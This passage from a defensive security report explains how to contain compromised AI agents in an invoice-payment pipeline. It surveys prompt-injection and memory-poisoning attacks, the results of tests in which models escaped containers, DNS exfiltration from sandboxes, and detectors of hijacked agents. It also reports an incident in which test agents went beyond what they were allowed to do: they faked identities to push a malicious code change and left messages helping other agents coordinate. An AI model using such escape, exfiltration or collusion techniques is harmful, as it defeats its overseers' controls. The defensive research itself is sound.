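| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES without policy | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 52.5% |

The policy stopped the attacks in both designs. Hiding data in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks it had lost under the policy, because it could handle an untrusted value without making its conversation untrusted. A stronger model also helped. FIDES with its policy completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1.

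Two features of the test make the zero less impressive. The researchers treated as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use and may trust one of them. The policies also did not generally check the values inside a tool call, so they could stop an email from causing an unrequested payment but would not by themselves catch a false account number in a requested one.

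In the invoice pipeline, the €4,800 stays untrusted no matter how many agents copy or summarise it. A policy that required trusted values throughout would therefore block every payment based on an email. Ordinary code can solve this by comparing the amount with the purchase order and then paying the trusted figure on the order.

There is little evidence of production use. Microsoft has released FIDES's code with a tutorial. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes changes to make CaMeL suitable for large companies, partly because Python's flexible typing and error handling make strong guarantees difficult. Neither shows that a company relies on these designs for real payments.

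### Labels lost between agents

Protecting each agent separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database's contents as data and kept to their plans. The orchestrator put the summary into its written request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

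Multi-CaMeL is designed to prevent "boundary laundering", in which untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. It gives each request two channels. One carries an instruction that the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and the other carries data that this model cannot see. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Labels stay attached to the data, so the receiving agent's policies can still use them.

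The test of multi-CaMeL used a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks in each setup, so a model with no successful attacks could still have a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%. The current interpreter can also miss cases where untrusted data affects a value indirectly, by determining which branch of a program runs.

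ControlValve restricts the order of actions instead. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that a language model first uses only trusted information to write a graph of permitted steps and rules for each connection between steps. During the task, code checks each action against the graph, and a second model judges whether the action satisfies the rules. If the first model writes rules that are too loose, they stay in force for the whole task.

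The invoice pipeline's steps rarely change, so the developer can write the graph by hand and avoid part of this weakness. Code would then block a direct request from the mail reader to the payer. A false account number would still get through because it travels along permitted connections.

SafeFlow, a 2026 system from Dai and colleagues, tracks labels across a whole workflow and delays irreversible actions until the end. This lets it block, for example, an email containing a password that another agent read three steps earlier. It cut average attack success from 69.3% to 12.7%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from about 95% to 91%. On harmful workflows, it added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds.

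SafeFlow blocked a smaller share of attacks in its tests than CaMeL and FIDES did in theirs, though the benchmarks differed. A likely reason is that a language model assigns many of SafeFlow's labels, and an attacker can mislead that model. One set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) raised the attack rate to 32.3%.

### The cost in flexibility

Companies use agents partly because agents can respond to situations that nobody planned for, and strict formats take away some of this ability. Tests of multi-CaMeL measured this loss. The figures below give the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each model completed, with the success rate of attacks on the undefended system for comparison.

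| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Fable 5's completion figures leave out the many harmless tasks it refused, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the drop in completion modest for the strongest models. That is fair for Fable 5 on this benchmark, but GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 percentage points. On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, Fable 5 lost 20.5 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8.0.

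The best argument against CaMeL is that no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without it, so on this benchmark the company would complete a quarter fewer tasks for no measured benefit. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers warn that participants in a large public competition successfully attacked every leading model tested. The protection's value depends on what an attacker could gain.

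Most failures occurred because the need for an extra step became clear only after the agent had seen some data, when its plan was already fixed. In other cases, an agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the agent that had requested the data continued without noticing.

Invoice processing should lose less from this than general office work, because its fields and steps are mostly known in advance. The travel, property and insurance tasks in the firewall study were similarly predictable, and typed messages caused little loss there. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect a greater loss in open-ended work such as programming, where more of the content has to be free text. A developer can estimate the loss for the invoice pipeline by running last year's invoices through the format and counting how many would need a person to handle them.

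*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed many arrangements of agents without running a language model and found that confining sensitive tools to specific agents can reduce the loss. The invoice pipeline does this by giving only the payer access to the bank. The paper also found that densely connected systems tended to lose less, so cutting connections may increase the loss from enforcing labels.

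### Shared memory as a delayed message

An entry in shared memory works like a message that another agent reads later. Restricting messages therefore achieves little if the agent that reads mail can leave a free-text note there for the agent that makes payments. Yang and colleagues list the choices that matter: whether memory belongs to one agent or several, how long it lasts, and whether new agents inherit copies. These choices also determine whether anyone can later trace, revoke or repair a bad entry.

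A harmful entry in shared memory is most dangerous when it does nothing at first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical destructive rule that sits in shared memory for months until an ordinary-looking email triggers it. Deleting the email or replacing the model would leave the rule in place.

The paper also calculates how such text could spread between two kinds of agents. Within each kind, one infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so an outbreak confined to that kind would die out. But each kind can infect the other, which raises the combined reproduction number to 1.092, just above the threshold of 1 at which spread sustains itself. Isolating agents from outside content and limiting what persists cut the combined number to 0.381. The rates are illustrative, but they show why a developer should not assess each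 group of agents separately.

The first precaution is to split the store along the same lines as the pipeline. Each invoice agent already has its own memory. If the ledger clerk and the reviewer need common notes about suppliers, they can share a small store that the other four can neither read nor write. Every entry in it should be typed and carry a record like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | Who sets it |
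|---|---|---|
| Fact | Supplier 208: delivery disputed | The ledger clerk, from a fixed list |
| Writer | Ledger clerk | The store, from the agent's credential |
| Origin | Email in job 4471, untrusted | The store, from the job's labels |
| Derived from | Entry 88 | The store, from what the agent had read |
| Expiry | 30 days | The store |

Code has to fill in the last four parts, because a hijacked agent could otherwise describe a stranger's claim as company policy. Knowing which agent wrote an entry is not enough, because the ledger clerk may be working correctly and still record something false from an email.

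A summary should take the label of the least trusted entry it draws on, as in FIDES. Otherwise, information from that entry will carry a more trusted label than it should. A bad entry may affect the summary without showing in its wording. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' actions, stresses that data can do harm by influencing an agent even when the content looks harmless.

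Expiry limits how long a planted entry can stay in shared memory. This limit fails if an agent copies the entry and the copy gets a new 30-day expiry period, so copies and summaries should keep the earliest expiry date among their sources.

Suppose staff learn on Thursday that Monday's email was fraudulent. The store can delete entry 88, then follow the "derived from" links to delete everything based on it. This will probably delete some good entries too, since the store has to treat an agent's later notes as dependent on everything the agent had read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this "over-tainting" as a general problem with labels and says that keeping data in separate variables reduces it.

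Restoring Sunday's backup is simpler, but it loses the week's good entries and helps only if the backup contains no bad entries. Jing and colleagues warn that shared memory makes rollback much harder than with one agent. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes an earlier system, also called SafeFlow, that groups agents' actions into transactions it can reverse, though a completed bank payment can't be reversed this way.

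Good measurements of memory defences are hard to find. *AgentGuardian* credits a system called DRIFT with isolating suspicious memory entries, and Jing and colleagues cite AgentSafe, which limits sharing between agents by arranging data in levels. Neither account gives a success rate against poisoned memory. The "memory poisoning" test in the four-agent experiment involved a compromised validator rather than poisoned entries in a store, so it does not measure defences against poisoned memory. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory to future work and advise against carrying earlier conversations into a new request.

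Until better tests exist, the payer is safest with no long-term memory. It can start each job with only the approved payment and its token, so a false note from Monday cannot reach it on Thursday.

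## Isolating runtimes, shared services and outbound connections

A typed message protects the payer only if the mail reader has no other way to influence the payer. Malicious code in the mail reader could ignore the message format and look for a shared folder, a credential on the machine or an open internet connection. The developer therefore needs to isolate each agent's code and set rules for everything it can contact.

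### Processes, containers and small virtual machines

The lightest boundary is a restricted process, an ordinary program that the operating system blocks from most files and connections. A container also gives the program its own files and network settings. Both use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let an attacker escape. gVisor reduces this risk by running a program between the container and the kernel to handle most of the container's requests. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

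| Boundary | What the agent's code still shares with the host |
|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, plus any files and connections the rules allow |
| Container | The kernel |
| gVisor | The few kernel functions that gVisor itself uses |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine |

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one server with their default settings. They ran 28 checks for host details visible inside the sandbox. The container product revealed 10, including the disks' serial numbers. gVisor revealed two, and the three microVM products revealed one in total.

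They also counted the security flaws published over two years. All four flaws in runc, the program that started the containers, could help an attacker escape. gVisor had three flaws, none of which allowed an escape. Firecracker, the microVM software Amazon uses, had two that crossed the boundary to the host, though nobody had published a complete takeover using either. A low count can also mean that few people have looked. The microVM engine libkrun had no published flaws, but its developers ran no public automated testing for them either.

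Insecure settings can undermine a good design. The container product ran its sandboxes in a "privileged" mode that switches off several protections, and customers could change this only by editing the product's source code.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can exploit such mistakes by putting them in containers with known weaknesses and asking them to get out. GPT-5 succeeded in half of its attempts across 18 tasks, and many attempts cost about a dollar. Claude Mythos Preview later escaped at least once in every task, although it had 40 times the token budget. Because the researchers planted the weaknesses, these results are limited evidence of whether models could escape a patched and carefully configured container. During development, however, models also got out using default login credentials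 that the researchers had accidentally left on the surrounding virtual machine.

Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum isolation and put a container inside it. According to *Tide* (2026), large hosted services such as OpenAI Codex and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore already run each agent in its own microVM, which meets that minimum.

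### What stronger isolation costs

Isolating an agent's runtime adds relatively little delay if the agent spends most of its time waiting for a model. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which gives every job a new Firecracker virtual machine, reports startup times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Sandlock* (2026) restricts a process instead and aims to start in less than 10 milliseconds. The difference matters to a company that runs thousands of 50-millisecond scripts, but hardly matters to one that uses agents to pay invoices. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection in a healthcare deployment, where the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. File reads had an overhead of 20% to 40%.

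Platforms can hide the start-up time by keeping a pool of virtual machines ready. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a sandbox reused by several users becomes a channel between their sessions, so the pool should contain only unused machines and the platform should discard each one after its job.

Memory is the main expense. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) found that about 90% of the Chinese AI company's production sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processing power they had requested. An operator can save money by running many sandboxes on one machine, but microVMs tend to keep memory they no longer need, which limits how many fit. In tests with coding agents, *ParaCell* (2026) measured an average memory overhead of 15.9% for an existing memory manager and 0.4% for its own design. If each of the six invoice agents used half a gigabyte, a 15.9% overhead would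 add about half a gigabyte in total. That expense is trivial for one company, but the same overhead would be expensive for a platform with a million agents.

Upkeep may be a bigger burden than either. The makers of the underlying software usually released a fix on the day they disclosed a flaw, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that products built on it took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions. A company that runs its own microVMs has to update the host, the virtual machine software and the kernel inside each machine.

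### Credentials, folders and code interpreters

A microVM can't protect a credential that the cloud provider delivers inside it. Zenity's attack on AgentCore obtained such credentials from the metadata service. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management products, shows in *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* that all four AgentCore environments it studied use the same design: two for running agents, one for running code and one for browsing.

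An attacker who holds one particular cloud permission can run commands with full privileges inside an agent's virtual machine, bypassing the agent's guardrails without having to deceive the model. Amazon's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission.

The metadata service runs on the machine that hosts the microVM, so requests to it don't pass through an outbound filter elsewhere on the network. The protection has to come from the cloud account's settings. BeyondTrust recommends blocking the command permission for everyone except a short list of approved users, and checking who may attach roles to new resources. Code interpreters and browsers can run without a role, so that there are no role credentials to steal. Agent environments require a role, so the developer has to narrow its permissions instead of accepting an overbroad default.

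A code interpreter runs programs the model writes. The mail reader might use one to open a supplier's spreadsheet. Because its purpose is to run unfamiliar code, the developer should assume that an attacker will control it. It needs its own microVM, which has no role or network connection and is destroyed when the current job ends.

The two flaws in AgentCore's development kit show the value of not attaching a role. A helper that installed software packages in the interpreter did not properly check the package names it received. Amazon fixed this, BeyondTrust found a way around the fix, and Amazon fixed it again. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), the bulletin on the second flaw, tells customers who cannot update not to give the helper package names from a model or an untrusted source. Mascellino reports that Firecracker's isolation held throughout, and that the flaws exposed credentials only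 where a customer had attached a role. Customers without a role were therefore protected from credential theft even before the first fix.

Mounted folders need similar care because a mount deliberately opens the sandbox's boundary by making a folder on the host appear inside it. Writable host folders and access to the control service of Docker, a common container system, were among the easiest ways to escape in Marchand and colleagues' tests. The mail reader should receive only the attachments for its current job, in a read-only folder, and no agent should be able to contact the service that starts containers.

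### Outbound connections

An outbound filter should refuse every connection that is not on an approved list. In the invoice pipeline, all six agents need to contact the language model, which normally runs outside their virtual machines. The mail reader also needs access to the mailbox, the ledger clerk needs the accounting database, and the payer needs the program that holds the bank credential. Only the web researcher needs public websites.

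The filter must cover name lookups as well as connections. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) found that this mode let code look up public internet names, although Amazon had advertised it as completely isolated. Because a lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, code can send data out in the name and receive instructions in the answer.

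BeyondTrust reported this to Amazon in September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It blocked the route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. Amazon had said the lookups were needed to reach its S3 storage service, which the mode was meant to allow. For complete control, it recommended running the interpreter in a private network. That option is stronger, but the customer has to set up and maintain the connection points, access rules and lookup filter.

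A list of domain names also can't distinguish reading a site's pages from posting messages or uploading files to it. *Sandlock* therefore recommends filtering by the type of request and the part of the site as well. The web researcher could then load a company register's search page but not submit a form. It could still send data out in the addresses of the pages it requests, so the limits on what it receives remain necessary.

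### The proxy as a target

The program that enforces the list of approved connections is usually a proxy, which makes those connections on the agents' behalf. It needs wider network access than any agent, so an attacker who takes it over can make connections that aren't on the list. OpenAI's package server failed in this way in July 2026.

*Airlock*, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft, puts the agent and the program that enforces its restrictions in separate virtual machines. Hardware protects the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network or storage device of its own, so each request goes through the enforcing program's machine, which checks it and holds the credentials. These checks still apply if an attacker takes complete control of the agent's machine.

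In tests, the design slowed file operations and short network messages by less than 15%, but cut network throughput by 51% to 70%. These slowdowns would rarely matter for an agent that mostly exchanges text with a model. The design is a prototype for Arm processors, tested on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. It also does not guarantee protection against misuse of services that the policy permits.

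Until something like *Airlock* is available as a product, a company can run the proxy in its own ordinary virtual machine, separate from the agents. A firewall beyond the proxy should enforce the same list of allowed destinations, so that a hijacked proxy cannot connect anywhere else. The proxy has to decrypt a request to check which part of a site it concerns, and it can then read any password or token inside. The payer needs only one destination, so checking the destination alone is probably safer for it.

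### The open internet in AISI's tests

AISI's 122 cyber test runs provide the clearest evidence of what agents may do when no list restricts their outbound connections. The runs covered two simulated networks and seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

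The 19 unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable rates, because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort and later agents built on what it left behind.

That agent proposed its malicious change to a project on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical report, the agent seemed to mistakenly believe that the project was connected to its task. It created false identities to endorse the change and emailed the project's maintainers. A maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

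No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, since the permitted connection was enough. The other causes AISI lists include a mistake in some prompts that made the task look impossible by legitimate means, and the lack of an instruction to leave outsiders alone. Correct instructions would not have fully fixed the problem, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

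AISI is now adding the detailed network controls from its other evaluations to these tests, and will require a justification for any internet access. GitHub is a common source of tools, but a list of allowed sites that included all of GitHub could have left the most serious route open. Copying the necessary tools to an internal server beforehand would have closed that route.

### Shared services as channels

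The agents in AISI's tests also used GitHub to communicate. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Like OpenAI's package server, a file store, job queue, public website or any other service can become a channel if one agent can change it and another can read it.

| Option | What still gets through | Upkeep |
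|---|---|---|
| Read-only mirror | A tampered package reaches every agent that installs it | Staff have to approve and copy each new package |
| One instance per segment | Agents in the same segment can leave messages for one another | Each segment has another server to update |
| No shared service | Anything already in the software image from which an agent starts | Staff have to rebuild the image for every change |

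A package mirror is not read-only if it fetches missing packages when an agent requests them. Each fetch changes what other agents can find on the mirror, so one agent can use it to signal another. Fetching on request also means the mirror needs its own internet connection. A separate machine that no agent can contact should fill the mirror instead.

The invoice agents' software rarely changes, so the developer can build it into the agents' images and do without a package server. A coding pipeline that requires new packages every day would probably need a mirror.

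The agents will still share some services. Every agent uses the language model, so the developer should switch off any feature that stores files or conversations where another agent could retrieve them. Every agent also has to write to the logs, but none of the six needs permission to read or delete them.

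## Detecting a compromised agent and cutting it off

Isolation limits what a compromised agent can do, but the agent keeps trying until a person or a program stops it. Companies must decide how soon to stop it and how much to switch off, as they already do with human intruders. Two attacks on British retailers in April 2025 show why these decisions matter.

### The Co-op and Marks & Spencer

Both companies described their attacks to MPs at the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *UK economic security* (2025) hearing on 8 July 2025. Rob Elsey, who runs the Co-op's IT, said an attacker had impersonated an employee and answered enough security questions to get the employee's account reset. The attacker began misusing the account about an hour later, on 25 April, and automatic alerts brought in staff within minutes. Staff spent the next 12 to 24 hours locking accounts, and had restricted remote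 access by that Sunday.

The attacker had already left software inside the network, and the following Thursday it tried to contact a hostile website. The Co-op's defences blocked the addresses they recognised, but staff were watching about 4,000 web contacts a minute and could not be sure the list of blocked addresses was complete. They paused all communication in that zone, rebuilt about 40 key systems and restored service after about 14 days. The attacker copied members' names, contact details and dates of birth, but never deployed ransomware. The shops, payments and online business were on separate parts of the network and kept working.

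An attacker got into Marks & Spencer (M&S) on 17 April, also by impersonation, and the company noticed two days later. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that he believed a ransomware operation called DragonForce was involved. M&S shut down systems too, including online shopping, which cost it roughly £10 million in profit each week. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S Chair Details Ransomware Attack, Declines to Confirm if Payment Was Made* reports that the company had to shut down large parts of its systems because the older ones were hard to segment.

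The comparison gives some support to disconnecting early, but it cannot isolate the effect of doing so. Both companies disconnected systems, though Norman thought the Co-op had done so "probably more radically". The Co-op also detected its attacker sooner and seems to have had better-separated systems, and either could explain why it escaped ransomware.

The costs are also hard to compare. M&S expected to lose £300 million in profit before insurance and savings. Co-op (2026) estimates that its response cost £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit, so even a successful disconnection was expensive. M&S (2026) reports a 28.8% fall in annual pre-tax profit, but other changes affected that year's accounts, including the consolidation of the online grocer Ocado Retail.

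The Co-op could pause a whole zone and keep its tills running because they were outside it. Similarly, a developer who can stop only the payer in the invoice pipeline will hesitate less than one who has to switch off all six agents.

### Signals a pipeline already produces

The restrictions described so far produce warnings as a by-product, since each of them refuses something.

| Signal | Example | Possible innocent cause |
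|---|---|---|
| Refused request | The mail reader tries to open the ledger | A developer moved a task and forgot a permission |
| Message outside the expected format | The amount field contains a sentence | An invoice has an odd layout |
| Unusual tool use | The ledger clerk opens 300 purchase orders for one invoice | Somebody is preparing the annual accounts |
| Use of a decoy credential | A program presents a fake bank key | A security scan found the key |

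Using a decoy is the most telling of these signs because no task requires it. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested decoys on AgentDojo. They gave agents three fake tools, with names such as "export_all_user_data", planted five fake credentials and compared the values in real tool calls with an approved list. The traps caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini followed (90.7%) and all 125 that GPT-5-mini followed. They raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs with GPT-4o-mini, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.79%.

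Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-5-mini an attack success rate of zero, so the figure of 125 probably includes attacks that the model began to follow but that failed. The fake credentials triggered no alerts in the standard tests, because the agents had no reason to open the files containing them, but they did trigger alerts when attacks specifically sought credentials. On GPT-4o-mini, most detections came from the approved list. The invoice pipeline's policy check does nearly the same job, so the developer can get much of this benefit by sending the check's refusals to someone who will read them.

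Attackers who knew about the traps rarely got past them, but two attacks on DeepSeek-V3 did, by putting stolen credentials in a password-change field that the list didn't cover.

### Tracing spread through the graph of agents

A hijacked web researcher that sends false information in the right format sets off none of these alarms. Some researchers therefore look for signs of compromise in how the agents' messages affect one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, do this after each round of conversation:

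1. A program converts the agents' messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It arranges them as a graph in which the agents are points and their messages are links.
2. A neural network trained on labelled attacks estimates the probability that each agent is compromised, using its own text and its neighbours'.
3. The program cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags.

An attack through tools on a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents left 36.5% of them misbehaving after three rounds without G-Safeguard, and 3.0% with it. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, the share was higher with the defence (29.2%) than without it (20.8%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker.

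*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such detectors are wrong. It compared a new method, AcMAS, with G-Safeguard and *BlindGuard* (2025), a graph detector that learns only from normal conversations. The ranges below cover five attack tests.

| Method | Compromised agents flagged, in rounds | Innocent agents flagged, in rounds | Compromised agents flagged, no fixed rounds | Innocent agents flagged, no fixed rounds |
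|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

When agents start work as tasks arrive, as they would in the invoice pipeline, G-Safeguard does little better than chance at identifying compromised agents. BlindGuard does worse, flagging uncompromised agents more often than compromised ones.

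AcMAS ignores the graph and looks inside the model. It records the model's internal activity, *h*, as the agent finishes a response, and compares it with the average, *μ*, from normal runs:

divergence = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

The check flags the agent if the divergence exceeds 0.12. About 50 normal runs are enough to set the average, and the check takes only a few milliseconds. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model such as Claude or GPT does not have. Xu and colleagues also leave open what happens if an attacker shifts the agent's behaviour gradually.

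Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a pipeline in constant use. If errors are independent, 26% of checks on six uncompromised agents will flag at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶). If each flag stopped an agent, the company would pay few invoices on time. Stopping an agent also disrupts the work that depends on it. In one test with five specialised agents, G-Safeguard's isolation cut the share of tasks that produced any final answer from 96% to 68%.

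*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the damage instead of cutting links. The system represents each agent in each round as a separate point, so it can follow an attack across rounds. A trained model starts from the three most suspicious points and traces connected ones. A second model then decides which are harmful and where the harm began. The system cleans the source, for example by removing a poisoned memory entry, and reruns everything that depended on it.

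In randomly connected groups, memory attacks affected 45.7% of agents with no defence, 18.3% with G-Safeguard and 7.7% with PropGuard. The whole system withstood 93.3% of these attacks with repair, but 85.0% when the researchers cut links instead. Yan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. In one of their examples, the trace started from three innocent agents and still found every real attacker, but it also blamed one innocent agent.

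Repair comes too late to stop a payment that has already been sent. *SAIGuard* (Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that intervenes earlier. It predicts how a message would change the agent receiving it and can block the message before delivery.

For now, the developer should use graph-based scores to decide which agent a person examines first. An agent's use of a decoy credential is a much better reason for stopping it automatically.

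### The cut-off procedure

Suppose the ledger clerk presents a decoy bank key. The response has seven steps, and their order matters.

1. **Stop its actions.** Pause the clerk's virtual machine without deleting it, because its memory may show what happened. Cancel any tool calls still waiting to run.
2. **Revoke its credentials.** Somebody may have copied them, so pausing the machine is not enough. Include job tokens and any other secret the clerk could read, and make the ledger refuse tokens that have not yet expired.
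3. **Block its messages.** Remove those already waiting in the reviewer's queue, and hold any payment based on an earlier one.
4. **Freeze shared memory.** Stop the other agents from reading it as well as writing to it, and save a copy for the investigation.
5. **Find what it influenced.** Follow the clerk's messages and the recorded origins of memory entries to every job, note and agent they reached.
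6. **Restore from before the compromise.** Count back from the first harmful input, which may be days older than the alert. Rebuild the clerk from a clean image and correct the entries it made in the ledger.
7. **Restart.** Issue new credentials, begin with a few invoices and have an employee check the results.

The first four steps should run as one script that finishes in seconds, since a person working through a checklist at night may skip one. The last three can take days. The Co-op kept its network block in place for about a week while it rebuilt.

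The fifth step has to distinguish the originally compromised agent from the agents it misled. *INFA-Guard* (2026) does this automatically, then replaces the attacking agents and corrects the output of the agents they infected. In the invoice pipeline, if a reviewer approved invoices because of the clerk's false entries, restarting the reviewer and rechecking those invoices may be enough.

Restarting the clerk without cleaning memory lets the compromise return, because the new copy has no record of the attack and treats a planted note like any other. Yang and colleagues point out that altered files, credentials and delegated permissions also remain after the source is removed.

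If the original email is still in the inbox marked as unprocessed, the restarted mail reader will open it again and may be hijacked within a minute. The developer has to move suspect emails out of the agents' reach before the restart, and fix whatever let the attack through. OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July 2026, and agents got out through the new one two days later.

### Forty minutes with access to the bank

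After an alert at Cloudflare in 2023, staff took 35 minutes to disable the intruder's account. If the alert itself takes a few minutes to fire, a well-prepared company might need 40 minutes in all to cut off an intruder. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds would make 480 calls in that time.

To see what this could cost, suppose the other defences have failed. An attacker controls the reviewer and the payer, has put false account numbers in the supplier file, and has enough open purchase orders to draw on. Every payment of €9,500 passes the policy check, because employees approve only amounts of €10,000 or more. The loss is then

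loss = *a* × *r* × max(0, *T* − *d*)

where *a* is the amount of each payment, *r* is the number of payments per hour, *T* is the time until someone cuts off the payer, and *d* is how long the system holds each payment before sending it. The formula assumes that the cut-off cancels held payments. Without a limit, the payer sends one payment a minute.

| Control | Cut off after 40 minutes | Cut off after 14 hours |
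|---|---|---|
| None | €380,000 | €7.98 million |
| One-hour delay | Nothing | €7.41 million |
| Limit of six payments an hour | €38,000 | €798,000 |
| Delay and limit | Nothing | €741,000 |

The 14-hour case is an attack that begins at 6 pm and goes unnoticed until 8 am. A one-hour delay prevents the whole loss when someone responds quickly, but hardly helps overnight. The rate limit cuts the loss by 90% in both cases, though a patient attacker can keep operating within the limit until morning.

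Two more rules would limit overnight losses. The system could hold every payment until an employee had looked through the list in the morning, so no money would leave while the office was empty. A cap of €50,000 on unattended payments in any 24 hours would stop the attack after five payments, or €47,500, even if the employee noticed nothing wrong.

These controls cause little trouble here, because a supplier who waits 30 days for payment will seldom mind waiting another night. A limit of six payments an hour allows 48 in an eight-hour day, so a company that pays most of its invoices at the end of the month would need a higher limit. The delay and the limits belong in the program that holds the bank credential, where a hijacked payer cannot change them.

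Holding payments does not stop data theft, which cannot be undone once the data is copied. The Co-op's attacker copied members' details despite the fast response. Limiting how many records the ledger clerk may read per invoice would help more.

### Who may stop the pipeline

Someone with the authority to stop an agent has to be available when an alert comes in. OpenAI's on-call staff examined the agents' message board in June 2026 and advised against stopping the test. The Co-op's leadership had rehearsed almost exactly the attack it suffered, including who would take which role. Dominic Kendal-Ward, the company's general counsel, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the most useful preparation was deciding in advance how to make decisions under pressure.

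In the invoice pipeline, any employee in accounts or IT should be able to pause the payer without asking permission, because a mistaken pause delays payments by an hour or two. Restarting it should require two people. The policy check could also pause the payer automatically after a strong sign of compromise, such as the use of a decoy credential. No agent should be able to stop or restart another, because a hijacked one could then disable the reviewer.

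Attackers can exploit automatic shutdown. Someone who wants to harm or extort the company could send emails that tell the mail reader to call a fake tool. If each call stopped the pipeline, one email a day would keep suppliers unpaid. Yang and colleagues cite CORBA, an attack in which agents spread a blocked state to one another. False alarms can also make a real attack easier, because staff who have restarted the pipeline twenty times may not look closely at the next alert.

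The response should therefore begin with the smallest thing that could be at fault. The first time the mail reader calls a fake tool, the system can set aside that email, discard the mail reader's virtual machine and start a clean one with new credentials. This keeps an attacker's email from being processed further and delays the company's work by only a few seconds. If several emails trigger alarms within an hour, the system should alert a person. An alarm from the payer should always stop payments, because the payer handles no mail and a stranger should have no easy way to trigger its alarm.

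The company also needs another way to pay urgent bills during a shutdown. M&S's general counsel, Nick Folland, advised other businesses to make sure they can run on pen and paper. Elsey thought this was unsustainable and preferred a separate backup system for critical work. For a company with a few dozen invoices a day, an employee with a login to the bank's website would probably be enough.

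## Testing whether the containment holds

A company can rehearse a compromise as well as the shutdown it would require. Testers take over one agent on purpose and find out how much of the system they can reach from it.

### Replacing one agent at a time

Sending the mail reader a malicious email and checking whether it obeys does not separate the model's resistance from the strength of the boundaries around it. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a standard attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model looked nearly perfect.

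Testers can avoid this problem by assuming the agent is already compromised. *Parallax* calls this method "Assume-Compromise Evaluation" and sends forbidden tool calls straight to the program that should block them, without involving a model. The paper's own system blocked 277 of 280 such calls (98.9%) with default settings and all 280 with the strictest settings.

That method tests one boundary. In a pipeline the other agents have to be running too, because an attacker can work through them, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed. For the invoice pipeline, the test has six steps:

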